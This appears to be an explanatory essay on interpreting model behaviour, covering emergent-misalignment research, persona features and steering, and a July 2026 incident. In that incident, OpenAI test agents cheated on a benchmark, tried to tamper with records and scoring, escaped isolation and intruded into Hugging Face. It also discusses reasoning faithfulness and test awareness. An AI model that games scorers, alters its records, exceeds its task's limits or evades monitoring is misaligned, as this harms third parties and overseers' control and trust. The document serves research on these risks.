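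Betley and colleagues also trained one model on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests, and neither became broadly misaligned in the same way. In the most informative comparison, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with security holes, for example to use in teaching. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned either. The researchers infer that the intent suggested by the examples matters as well as their content.

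The percentages depend heavily on the questions. The 20% comes from eight selected questions, with GPT-4o scoring each answer for harm and coherence. On a list of 48 questions fixed in advance, only 6% of answers were misaligned, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected. The misalignment is therefore much broader than the training task, but stronger when a question looks like the training examples.

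### An explanation by character

Someone who read 6,000 insecure programs would have no reason to expect a model fine-tuned on them to praise dictators. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and how that person would behave in other situations. A model that has learned to predict web text can write like many kinds of people, and on this account fine-tuning changes which of them it writes like.

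Suppose, to simplify, that the model treats every answer as coming from one of two characters: a careful assistant (99% probability) or a malicious one (1%). The careful assistant would give a user insecure code without saying so 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such example raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would supply it, so the example does not change the probabilities.

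This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. After 6,000 examples the malicious character would be practically certain, yet four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable (though a malicious character need not answer every question harmfully). Nadaf calls this kind of explanation the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which training changes whatever helps with the narrow task and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour too.

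If the character account is right, bad advice on almost any subject should have a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, its first suggestion to a user who needed money quickly was to rob a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not make it broadly misaligned.

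Training a model on good examples in one field should also improve its behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice for 35 steps. Afterwards, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, which gave it no examples to copy, only a score that was higher for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, especially in a version without safety training. This experiment addressed the possibility that fine-tuning had simply copied the manner of the model that wrote the bad examples, which had been prompted to give wrong answers. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

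### Features that rose and fell after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside the model by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the version of GPT-4o that had only learned to predict text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised their average activity.

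A rise in a feature's activity does not show that the feature causes misalignment, so the researchers steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. They then selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as war criminals and fictional villains. It also responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity separates these role-playing prompts from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

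Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it answer like a comically evil character. Steering fine-tuned models away from the feature reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's summary, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The feature therefore can't be the only cause of misalignment in the second model.

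Fine-tuning also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a post from December 2025, examines the features that became less active. The feature that weakened most is normally active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, and on explanatory web text that reads like ChatGPT. Restoring this feature by steering reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, without making their answers incoherent. But steering the original model away from many of these helpful features did little to make it misaligned, so losing them is not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

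### A single direction

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so other groups reproduced the effect in smaller models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

They also cut the amount of training to almost nothing. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it. With the smallest kind of adapter, the output for an input x is

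Wx + b(a · x)

where a and b are single vectors. If the matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add a larger or smaller amount of the direction b, which makes it a kind of learned steering. One such adapter on a single matrix was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then looked for a direction in the activations by subtracting the average over a fine-tuned model's aligned answers from the average over its misaligned ones. Adding this vector to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from many differently fine-tuned models made them more aligned. The effect on the other models is the best evidence for a shared direction, because the method did not guarantee it. They also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment,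 and observed that when a model has several of these small adapters, different adapters may specialise in different kinds.

### Why training reaches the general solution

None of this explains why fine-tuning changes the model's general behaviour instead of only teaching it to write insecure code. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, so if it strengthens a general persona, doing so presumably helps reduce that loss.

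Wang and colleagues checked this without any training. They steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature and measured how well it predicted each set of advice. The loss fell on all the sets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Strengthening the feature is therefore one way for training on bad advice to reduce the loss, even if the advice is only about cars.

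*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a study cited in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This is weak evidence that no such model exists, since a different training method might produce one.

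In *Persona vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning to prevent a model from acquiring a bad trait. They steer the model towards the trait while fine-tuning it, and compare this to a vaccine. If steering already supplies the direction, the weights don't have to change as much to supply it, and the researchers can stop steering once training is over. Steering away from the trait after training also worked, but it made the model less capable.

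### Fine-tuning without the persona directions

Nadaf tried the opposite, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while preventing it from using its persona directions at all. To find those directions, Nadaf took the model before any bad fine-tuning and had it read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

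Repeating this in four domains gave four sets of directions, each spanning 4 of the 5,120 dimensions in the model's activations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random directions would overlap by less than 0.001. The shared part overlapped by only 0.18 with directions for writing style that Nadaf found in the same way, so it doesn't just represent a tone of voice.

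When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The first of these results doesn't show that the persona makes narrow bad behaviour generalise, because the model trained without the persona directions didn't learn the narrow behaviour either, so it had nothing to generalise. The 45.4% result is better evidence, since adding the directions caused broad misalignment without any bad examples.

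In another experiment, Nadaf compared the two accounts of why the misalignment spreads by dividing a fixed number of bad examples among four domains instead of taking them all from one. If examples are evidence about a character, bad behaviour in four domains is stronger evidence than in one. On the accumulation account, spreading the examples out should dilute their effect. Misalignment increased by more than Nadaf could explain by merging separately trained models or by the variety of the data.

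But the comparison that first suggested the character account did not give the expected result in this model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material. The expected difference appeared only in a measurement of how the first training step would change the probabilities of misaligned answers. It was small, and a first step on ordinary chat raised those probabilities more than a first step on insecure code did. The evidence that intent matters therefore comes mainly from larger models.

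### Predicting misbehaviour from the feature

If the same explanation covers both the feature and the conduct, a change in the feature should predict a change in conduct. Wang and colleagues tested this with sets of 6,000 training examples, varying the proportion that were bad. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already become more active when 5% of the examples were bad.

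They suggest using such features as an early warning. The experiment supports this only in part, because the models that misbehaved were separate models trained on more bad data, not later versions of the 5% models. A model trained on 5% bad examples might never misbehave noticeably, and the warning would then be a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the original model partly determines where the misalignment will appear.

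Reward hacking is a harder test because the feature was chosen without it. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on software tests, and also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat in about 80% of its programming tasks. Neither model gave a misaligned answer to any of the 44 questions, but both were more likely to answer questions that required tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

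The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a comparison model, so it indicated a problem that the main evaluation had missed, but not which problem. Steering towards it increased the removal of safety checks but not the confident answers without tools, which rose with a different feature associated with deception. Betley and colleagues cite work by Taylor and others in which reward hacking did lead to emergent misalignment, so whether it does may depend on the training examples or the evaluation questions.

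The toxic persona feature also helped to separate two effects that misalignment scores alone could not distinguish. After fine-tuning on answers written by people, GPT-4o sometimes scored as misaligned whether those answers were good or bad. The feature was not very active in these models, and many of their responses were garbled, so Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different effect from emergent misalignment.

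### Later comparisons and replications

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a stricter comparison than Wang and colleagues did, between the misaligned model and one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the subject cancel out. In each field, the 200 features with the largest increase relative to the second model are candidates for causing the misalignment, and the 200 with the largest decrease are candidates for re-aligning the model by steering. The paper prioritises features that rank highly in several fields, because they are less likely to reflect the subject of any one set of examples.

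The training method also seems to matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that LoRA moved the activations of Qwen2.5 models towards a persona direction, while fine-tuning all the weights moved them away from it. Broad misalignment was associated with movement towards that direction, not with a general loss of alignment. The paper also found that the persona is a partly shared set of directions rather than one universal axis, so a direction found in one model may work less well in another.

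Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and more bad advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. This is a reason to be cautious about other rapid recoveries, which may also depend partly on the form of the good examples.

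Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training. Rao and colleagues also looked for this turn and found it in the first round of training but not in the later ones, so it does not reliably accompany changes in behaviour. This counts against using the turn as a warning, but not against the persona features, which are measured differently.

### Whether "persona" adds anything to "direction"

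Adding a direction to a model's activations makes certain answers more likely, and calling that direction a persona implies that those answers belong together because one kind of character would give them. *A Case for Model Persona Research* proposes personas as a general way to predict how models behave in new situations, and loosely defines them as "collections of correlated propensities". On this definition, the term is useful if it helps researchers correctly predict which behaviours will become more or less common together, including behaviours that nobody has measured yet.

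So far they do so only partly. Steering towards the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, even though most of the misaligned models had learned from factually wrong advice. One of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different data also showed different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. These results are hard to reconcile with a single villainous character causing all the misbehaviour, though they could fit several characters contributing in varying proportions.

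Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by an estimate of how much each had contributed to a model's bad answers, instead of by how much its activity had changed. The same feature ranked first for a model fine-tuned on wrong health information and for another that was too ready to endorse its users' beliefs. Steering with this feature caused a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undue agreement.

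This feature is most active on heated political writing, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". "Direction" is a safer word than "persona" here, because a villain and a flatterer are different characters, and someone thinking in terms of personas would probably have looked for two features.

The persona label still has support from evidence other than misaligned answers. The feature also responds to prompts that tell a model to play a character, and Nadaf found related directions by changing only the description of the speaker. If the only evidence were the feature's effect on misaligned answers, calling it a toxic persona would be as poorly justified as calling part of the 6502 a Donkey Kong transistor. Together, these results suggest that the model represents something about who is speaking, and that this representation affects its conduct on many subjects.

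Fine-tuning might also damage that representation rather than just select a different speaker. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) contrasts a shift of the assistant towards harmful characters with a collapse in the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If only the assistant has shifted, the fine-tuned model should play a kindly doctor much as it did before, but after a collapse the doctor's answers should be harder to tell from other characters'. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while a second training objective keeps its other characters' questionnaire answers unchanged. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct and stable, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

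## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: explaining agents by their aims

A persona is meant to explain why a model behaves similarly in many situations. People more often explain a particular course of action by citing an aim. In August 2026, two teams published explanations of this kind for the same event, but they attributed different aims to the AI systems involved.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent was a copy of a language model that worked through a long task step by step, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an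 internal research model, and roughly 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account of what the agents had written and done, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

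### Why the agents didn't stop at the answers

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, and submit it. The instructions said that any other method would fail. But the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which made the task impossible for many agents.

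Within a few hours of the first post on their main message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. This was about two days before the intrusion. They could have stopped there if they had only wanted answers.

The agents went on because they had concluded, from the published paper on ExploitGym, that an automated scorer would also check the record of their work and fail an agent that had got its flag illegitimately. They called an agent "poisoned" if its calculated flag already appeared in its record, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. Wijk and colleagues believe that most activity on the message board from the evening of 9 July until the intrusion went into making cheating look legitimate. Agents tried to replace the programs they had to break into, alter their records or tamper with the scoring.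 The intrusion grew out of these projects, and Wijk and colleagues judge that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face might have held records of other ExploitGym runs, which could have contained clues.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI didn't use anything that checked the records, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. Someone who knew how the test worked, but not what the agents had concluded about it, would have expected them to submit that flag.

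Wijk and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

These numbers are weaker evidence than the order of events. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both reasons, so the split between 60 and 30 depends on how the classifier ranked the two reasons. An agent could also want another agent's record to learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

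### Other readings of the same records

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, a familiar kind of reward hacking. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July. Some evidence supports this. The agents' interest in Hugging Face began when one of them noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test.

One objection to OpenAI's reading is that the agents could already calculate their flags. A defender could reply that a flag was not a full solution, because the agents thought they also needed a legitimate way of getting it. This reply makes the two readings harder to separate for tasks that had a legitimate solution. It doesn't work for agents that were already confident their task was impossible, because there was no legitimate solution for them to steal.

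Another possibility is that the agents had learned to probe their surroundings whenever they got stuck, and that their stated reasons mattered less. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. After working on the problem for a long time, it tried to get around the restriction on internet access. This task didn't involve ExploitGym's scorer. OpenAI's review of the training records found that such probing had become more frequent during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The agents' reasoning in July partly fits this account, because many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

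The agents may also have been following each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some time beforehand, more than 90% joined the intrusion. Many took on a role without much deliberation. One noted that the intrusion was outside the scope of its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks this training led them to use improvised channels.

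These explanations are partly compatible. Training could have produced a general tendency to probe, the impossible tasks could have triggered it, and the mistaken belief about the scorer could have directed it at Hugging Face. OpenAI reports good evidence that the impossible tasks played a part. In its internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

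### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of explanations that cite beliefs and aims. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, a person predicts the move from the state of the machine's parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she predicts it from how the program is supposed to work, assuming nothing has broken. From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a player that wants to win and knows the position on the board, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it. Against a good program, most people can use only the intentional stance.

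Explaining the agents' behaviour by saying they wanted to understand the scorer takes the intentional stance. Saying they had a habit of probing is closer to the design stance, with training in place of a designer, because it predicts what the agents will do from what training rewarded.

Treating something as if it had aims is too easy to be informative by itself. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett gives the example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay where it is, but anyone could have predicted that without mentioning its desires. An aim is worth ascribing only if it reliably predicts behaviour that would otherwise be hard to foresee.

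Wijk and colleagues' explanation does fairly well by this standard. It accounts for agents that avoided looking at the correct answer, which would be very odd if they were trying to steal answers. However, Wijk and colleagues arrived at it after reading the records, so it fits the behaviour but has not yet predicted any.

It is also unclear whose aim it was. Some agents ended their own runs early, or risked crashing them, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that wanted only to pass its own task would not do this while it still had a chance. The records suggest a mixture of aims. One agent with much of its budget left agreed to give up its run after others pressed it, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero. Another set up an experiment on the scorer to help the group, but removed it minutes before submitting because it might have spoiled its own result.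 Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires an estimate of how it rates its own chances, as well as a general aim.

### What would happen if the test changed

The readings make different predictions about new versions of the test. In one version, OpenAI would use a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag, and would show the agents the scorer's code. This would be more informative than showing them code in which only the flag mattered, because every reading predicts that they would then submit their calculated flags and stop. The table gives the agents' expected interest in breaking into Hugging Face in the first version and two others.

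| Change | Aim of understanding the scorer | Aim of finding solutions | Habit of probing when stuck | Following other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can read the scorer's code | Falls | Continues | Continues | Continues if others go on |
| Agents get every known solution and a list of the impossible tasks | Continues | Falls | Continues on impossible tasks | Continues if others go on |
| Each agent works alone | Continues | Continues | Continues | Falls |

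The predictions are rough. For example, an agent that has read the scorer's code might still look for a way to tamper with it. But an experiment of this kind could distinguish between the interpretations, whereas further study of the July records would leave much the same ambiguities.

Neither report describes any of these changes. OpenAI did test the effect of different instructions on a version of ExploitGym. It replaced the brief, generic prompt used for research models with the prompt from Codex, its programming product. The Codex prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI also ran the model with the Codex software. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

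This result is compatible with all four readings and doesn't favour any of them, but it counts against the idea that the models pursue a high score at any cost. The experiment changed both the prompt and the surrounding software, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the instruction to stay within bounds.

Neither report presents evidence from inside the models, such as activations or the results of steering. OpenAI reviewed written reasoning, actions and final outputs from both training and the tests. Wijk and colleagues worked from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and locked away its weights.

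### What written reasoning leaves out

The case for any of these aims therefore depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning. This reasoning is better evidence than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added two numbers, because the agents wrote it before they acted and it became part of the input for their next step. It is also unusually candid, and many agents wrote that they were cheating. Although at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning. The researchers suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning.

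Candid reasoning can still leave out an important influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

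They also trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer and included a hint pointing to it. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates do not carry over directly to the agents of July 2026, which were newer models doing very different work. But they show that an agent's failure to mention a reason is only weak evidence that the reason played no part. GPT-5.6 Sol found a wish to help other agents in only 21 of the 100 records, but the influence of other agents could have been much greater than that suggests. A habit learned in training could also have influenced an agent that never mentioned it. A reason that an agent does mention, such as learning about the scorer, probably played some part, but the agent might have acted the same way without it.

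The length of the task matters too. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue that models have much more trouble concealing their reasoning when they must write out the steps to do the task. An intrusion that lasts for days needs such steps, so the records are probably a good guide to what the agents planned. They may be a weaker guide to why the agents joined, which the two reports disagree about, because that decision takes much less reasoning.

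For models of 2026, there is more evidence that written reasoning helps detect misconduct than that it explains why the misconduct happened. OpenAI found that the agents were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. It has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring only has to detect that an agent is planning something it shouldn't, not establish why.

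The reasoning can also be hard to understand. The agents wrote in clipped fragments full of their own jargon, and Wijk and colleagues were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. OpenAI has since said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor than before. If this trend continues in later models, explanations of their behaviour will need other evidence.

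### Checking an ascribed state inside the model

Anthropic has used evidence from inside its models to check one kind of belief ascribed to them. During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. It may have behaved well because it believed someone was testing it, and might behave worse in ordinary use. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's safety and testing, describes an attempt to investigate this.

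The researchers looked for directions and features in the model's activations that were associated with recognising an artificial situation. They then suppressed these while testing the model in scenarios designed to reveal misconduct. The model misbehaved more often when some of the directions were suppressed, though still less than other recent models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested probably made the model behave somewhat better. Its 2026 system cards describe further tests of this kind.

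This is stronger evidence than the model's own remarks, which it could have made without the thought affecting what it did next. But the experiment doesn't fully establish that the suppressed directions represent a belief about being tested. A feature that responds to fake or suspicious material might also make the model wary in general, and suppressing it could worsen behaviour by making the model less careful, whether or not it thought it was being tested. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the same steering should have little effect in situations the model already treats as real, but if general wariness is responsible, conduct should get worse there too. Another test is to strengthen the representation. If the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, steering that makes a realistic scenario seem artificial should improve its behaviour.

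Researchers could examine the Hugging Face case in a similar way, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a closed copy of the test. They would look for activations that differ depending on whether the agent believes the scorer checks its whole record or only the flag. They could then patch the activations for the flag-only belief into an agent that has calculated its flag but is still looking for clues about the scoring. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the aim, the agent should submit the flag and stop looking. This would be harder than the experiment on Claude, because a belief about one scoring rule is much more specific than a general sense of being in a test, and nobody has yet shown that the model represents such a belief in a form researchers can isolate.

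## Testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm

The experiment proposed for GPT-5.6 Sol, inserting one agent's belief into another, would test a claim about a single internal state. An algorithm usually has several intermediate values, and anyone who claims that a network carries it out has to identify the activations that hold each one. Philosophers have long worried that such matches are too easy to find, because someone who can choose them freely may be able to find any computation in any object.

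### Computation in a rock

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that even a rock can be described as running simple programs. Suppose a program has two states, A and B, and over seven minutes goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A rock's exact physical state changes all the time and never repeats, so Putnam could call its states during the odd minutes "A" and its states during the even minutes "B". Under these names the rock went through the same sequence as the program, and with other names it would match any other program of this kind. John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor.

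David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such a mapping covers only what actually happened. A program also determines what would have happened with another input or from another state. A machine that shows 101 for 89 + 12 is an adder only if it would have shown 68 for 23 + 45. If someone had warmed Putnam's rock in the third minute, it would have entered a state that the mapping did not include.

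Chalmers also found this requirement still too weak. A machine that gives the right outputs and keeps a complete record of its inputs needs very little else to count as running any simple program with those outputs, because someone can label the records with the names of the program's states. He therefore added that when a computation's state has several parts, each part must correspond to a separate part of the machine.

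### Swapping an intermediate sum

Researchers can put a neural network into an arbitrary state and see what it does next, which nobody can do with a rock. Causal abstraction, a method for comparing a network with an algorithm, uses this to test something like Chalmers's requirement experimentally. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that takes three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds a and b to get an intermediate sum S, and then adds c. A network that started with b + c, or added all three numbers at once, would give the same answers.

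Researchers first work out what the algorithm would output. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 15. If they run the algorithm on the base input but replace S with its value from the source input, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. They then try the same replacement in the network. They record the activations that they think hold S while the network processes (4, 5, 6), and insert them while it processes (1, 2, 3). The network passes the test if it outputs 12. This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention. The experiment proposed earlier for telling the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm was also an interchange intervention.

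One pass is weak evidence, especially for this pair of inputs. The network would also output 12 if the chosen activations held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10) instead of a + b. The three predictions agree because each source number is 3 more than the base number it replaces. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the base input (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which gives different predictions of 14 for a + b, 12 for b + c and 13 for a + c.

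The full test therefore requires the algorithm and the network to agree for every base input x and every source input x′:

A(x, S ← S(x′)) = N(x, L ← L(x′))

Here A is the algorithm, N is the network, and L is the set of activations matched with S. The arrow means "replaced by". Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs of inputs. The activations matched with c must pass the same test.

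For most tasks, researchers can try only a sample of pairs. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Even a network that always adds correctly can score badly. If L held only a, the patched network would output a′ + b + c, but the algorithm predicts a′ + b′ + c. These are equal only when b equals b′, so the score on random pairs would be about 10%.

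*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition. Each variable of the algorithm is matched to its own group of variables in the network, with a rule for translating the group's values into the variable's. The network may have variables left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. Because few real explanations fit exactly, the paper also defines approximate versions. One example is an adder that handles only multiples of ten. If it rounds every number down, its answer is 10 too low whenever the units carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits, so its average error is 4.5. A single number like this measures how inaccurate the explanation is without identifying carries as the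 source of every error.

In 2021 the researchers also tried the method on a harder task, deciding how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Their proposed algorithm compares the sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained further for this task, got 88% of the test cases right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the algorithm. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure. This suggests that the test was measuring something real, since the network that couldn't do the task also failed the test.

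### Searching for the matching activations

The test can fail because the network uses another algorithm, or because the researchers chose the wrong activations. A layer of only 16 neurons already has 65,535 possible groups of neurons to try. The values may not sit in separate neurons at all. Geiger and colleagues' theory paper describes a small model that stores two values, x₁ and x₂, in two neurons:

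y₁ = x₁ cos 20° + x₂ sin 20°

y₂ = −x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The two neurons store the two values along axes tilted by 20°, so replacing either neuron changes both values. Rotating the axes back lets a researcher replace one value without changing the other.

Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such directions by training. The patched activations are

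h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_source − h)

where h contains the base run's activations and the columns of R are k directions at right angles to each other. The formula replaces the part of h that lies along those directions and keeps the rest. Training adjusts R, but not the network, until the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, searches in this way.

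This search is far quicker than trying groups of neurons one by one. But it maximises the same score that researchers then cite as evidence, so a high score may be due more to the power of the search than to how the network works.

### Many explanations of six neurons

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests single out one explanation, using a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

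They first took the approach of researchers who look for a circuit and then interpret it. They listed every sub-network and kept those that computed XOR without the rest of the network. Many did so perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, and again found many that were consistent with all the activations.

A single neuron can be read as two different logic gates, with both readings correct for every input. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

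Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and searching the network for neurons that matched it. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "at least one input but not both" or as "only the first or only the second". They tested only two algorithms, and the network matched both with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Several different sets of neurons matched each algorithm perfectly.

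Some of this variety may be harmless. If the first hidden layer passes a value on to the second, researchers can patch that value in either layer, and the two locations may be successive stages of one process. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which seems too strict in such cases. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they involve different intermediate steps for the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

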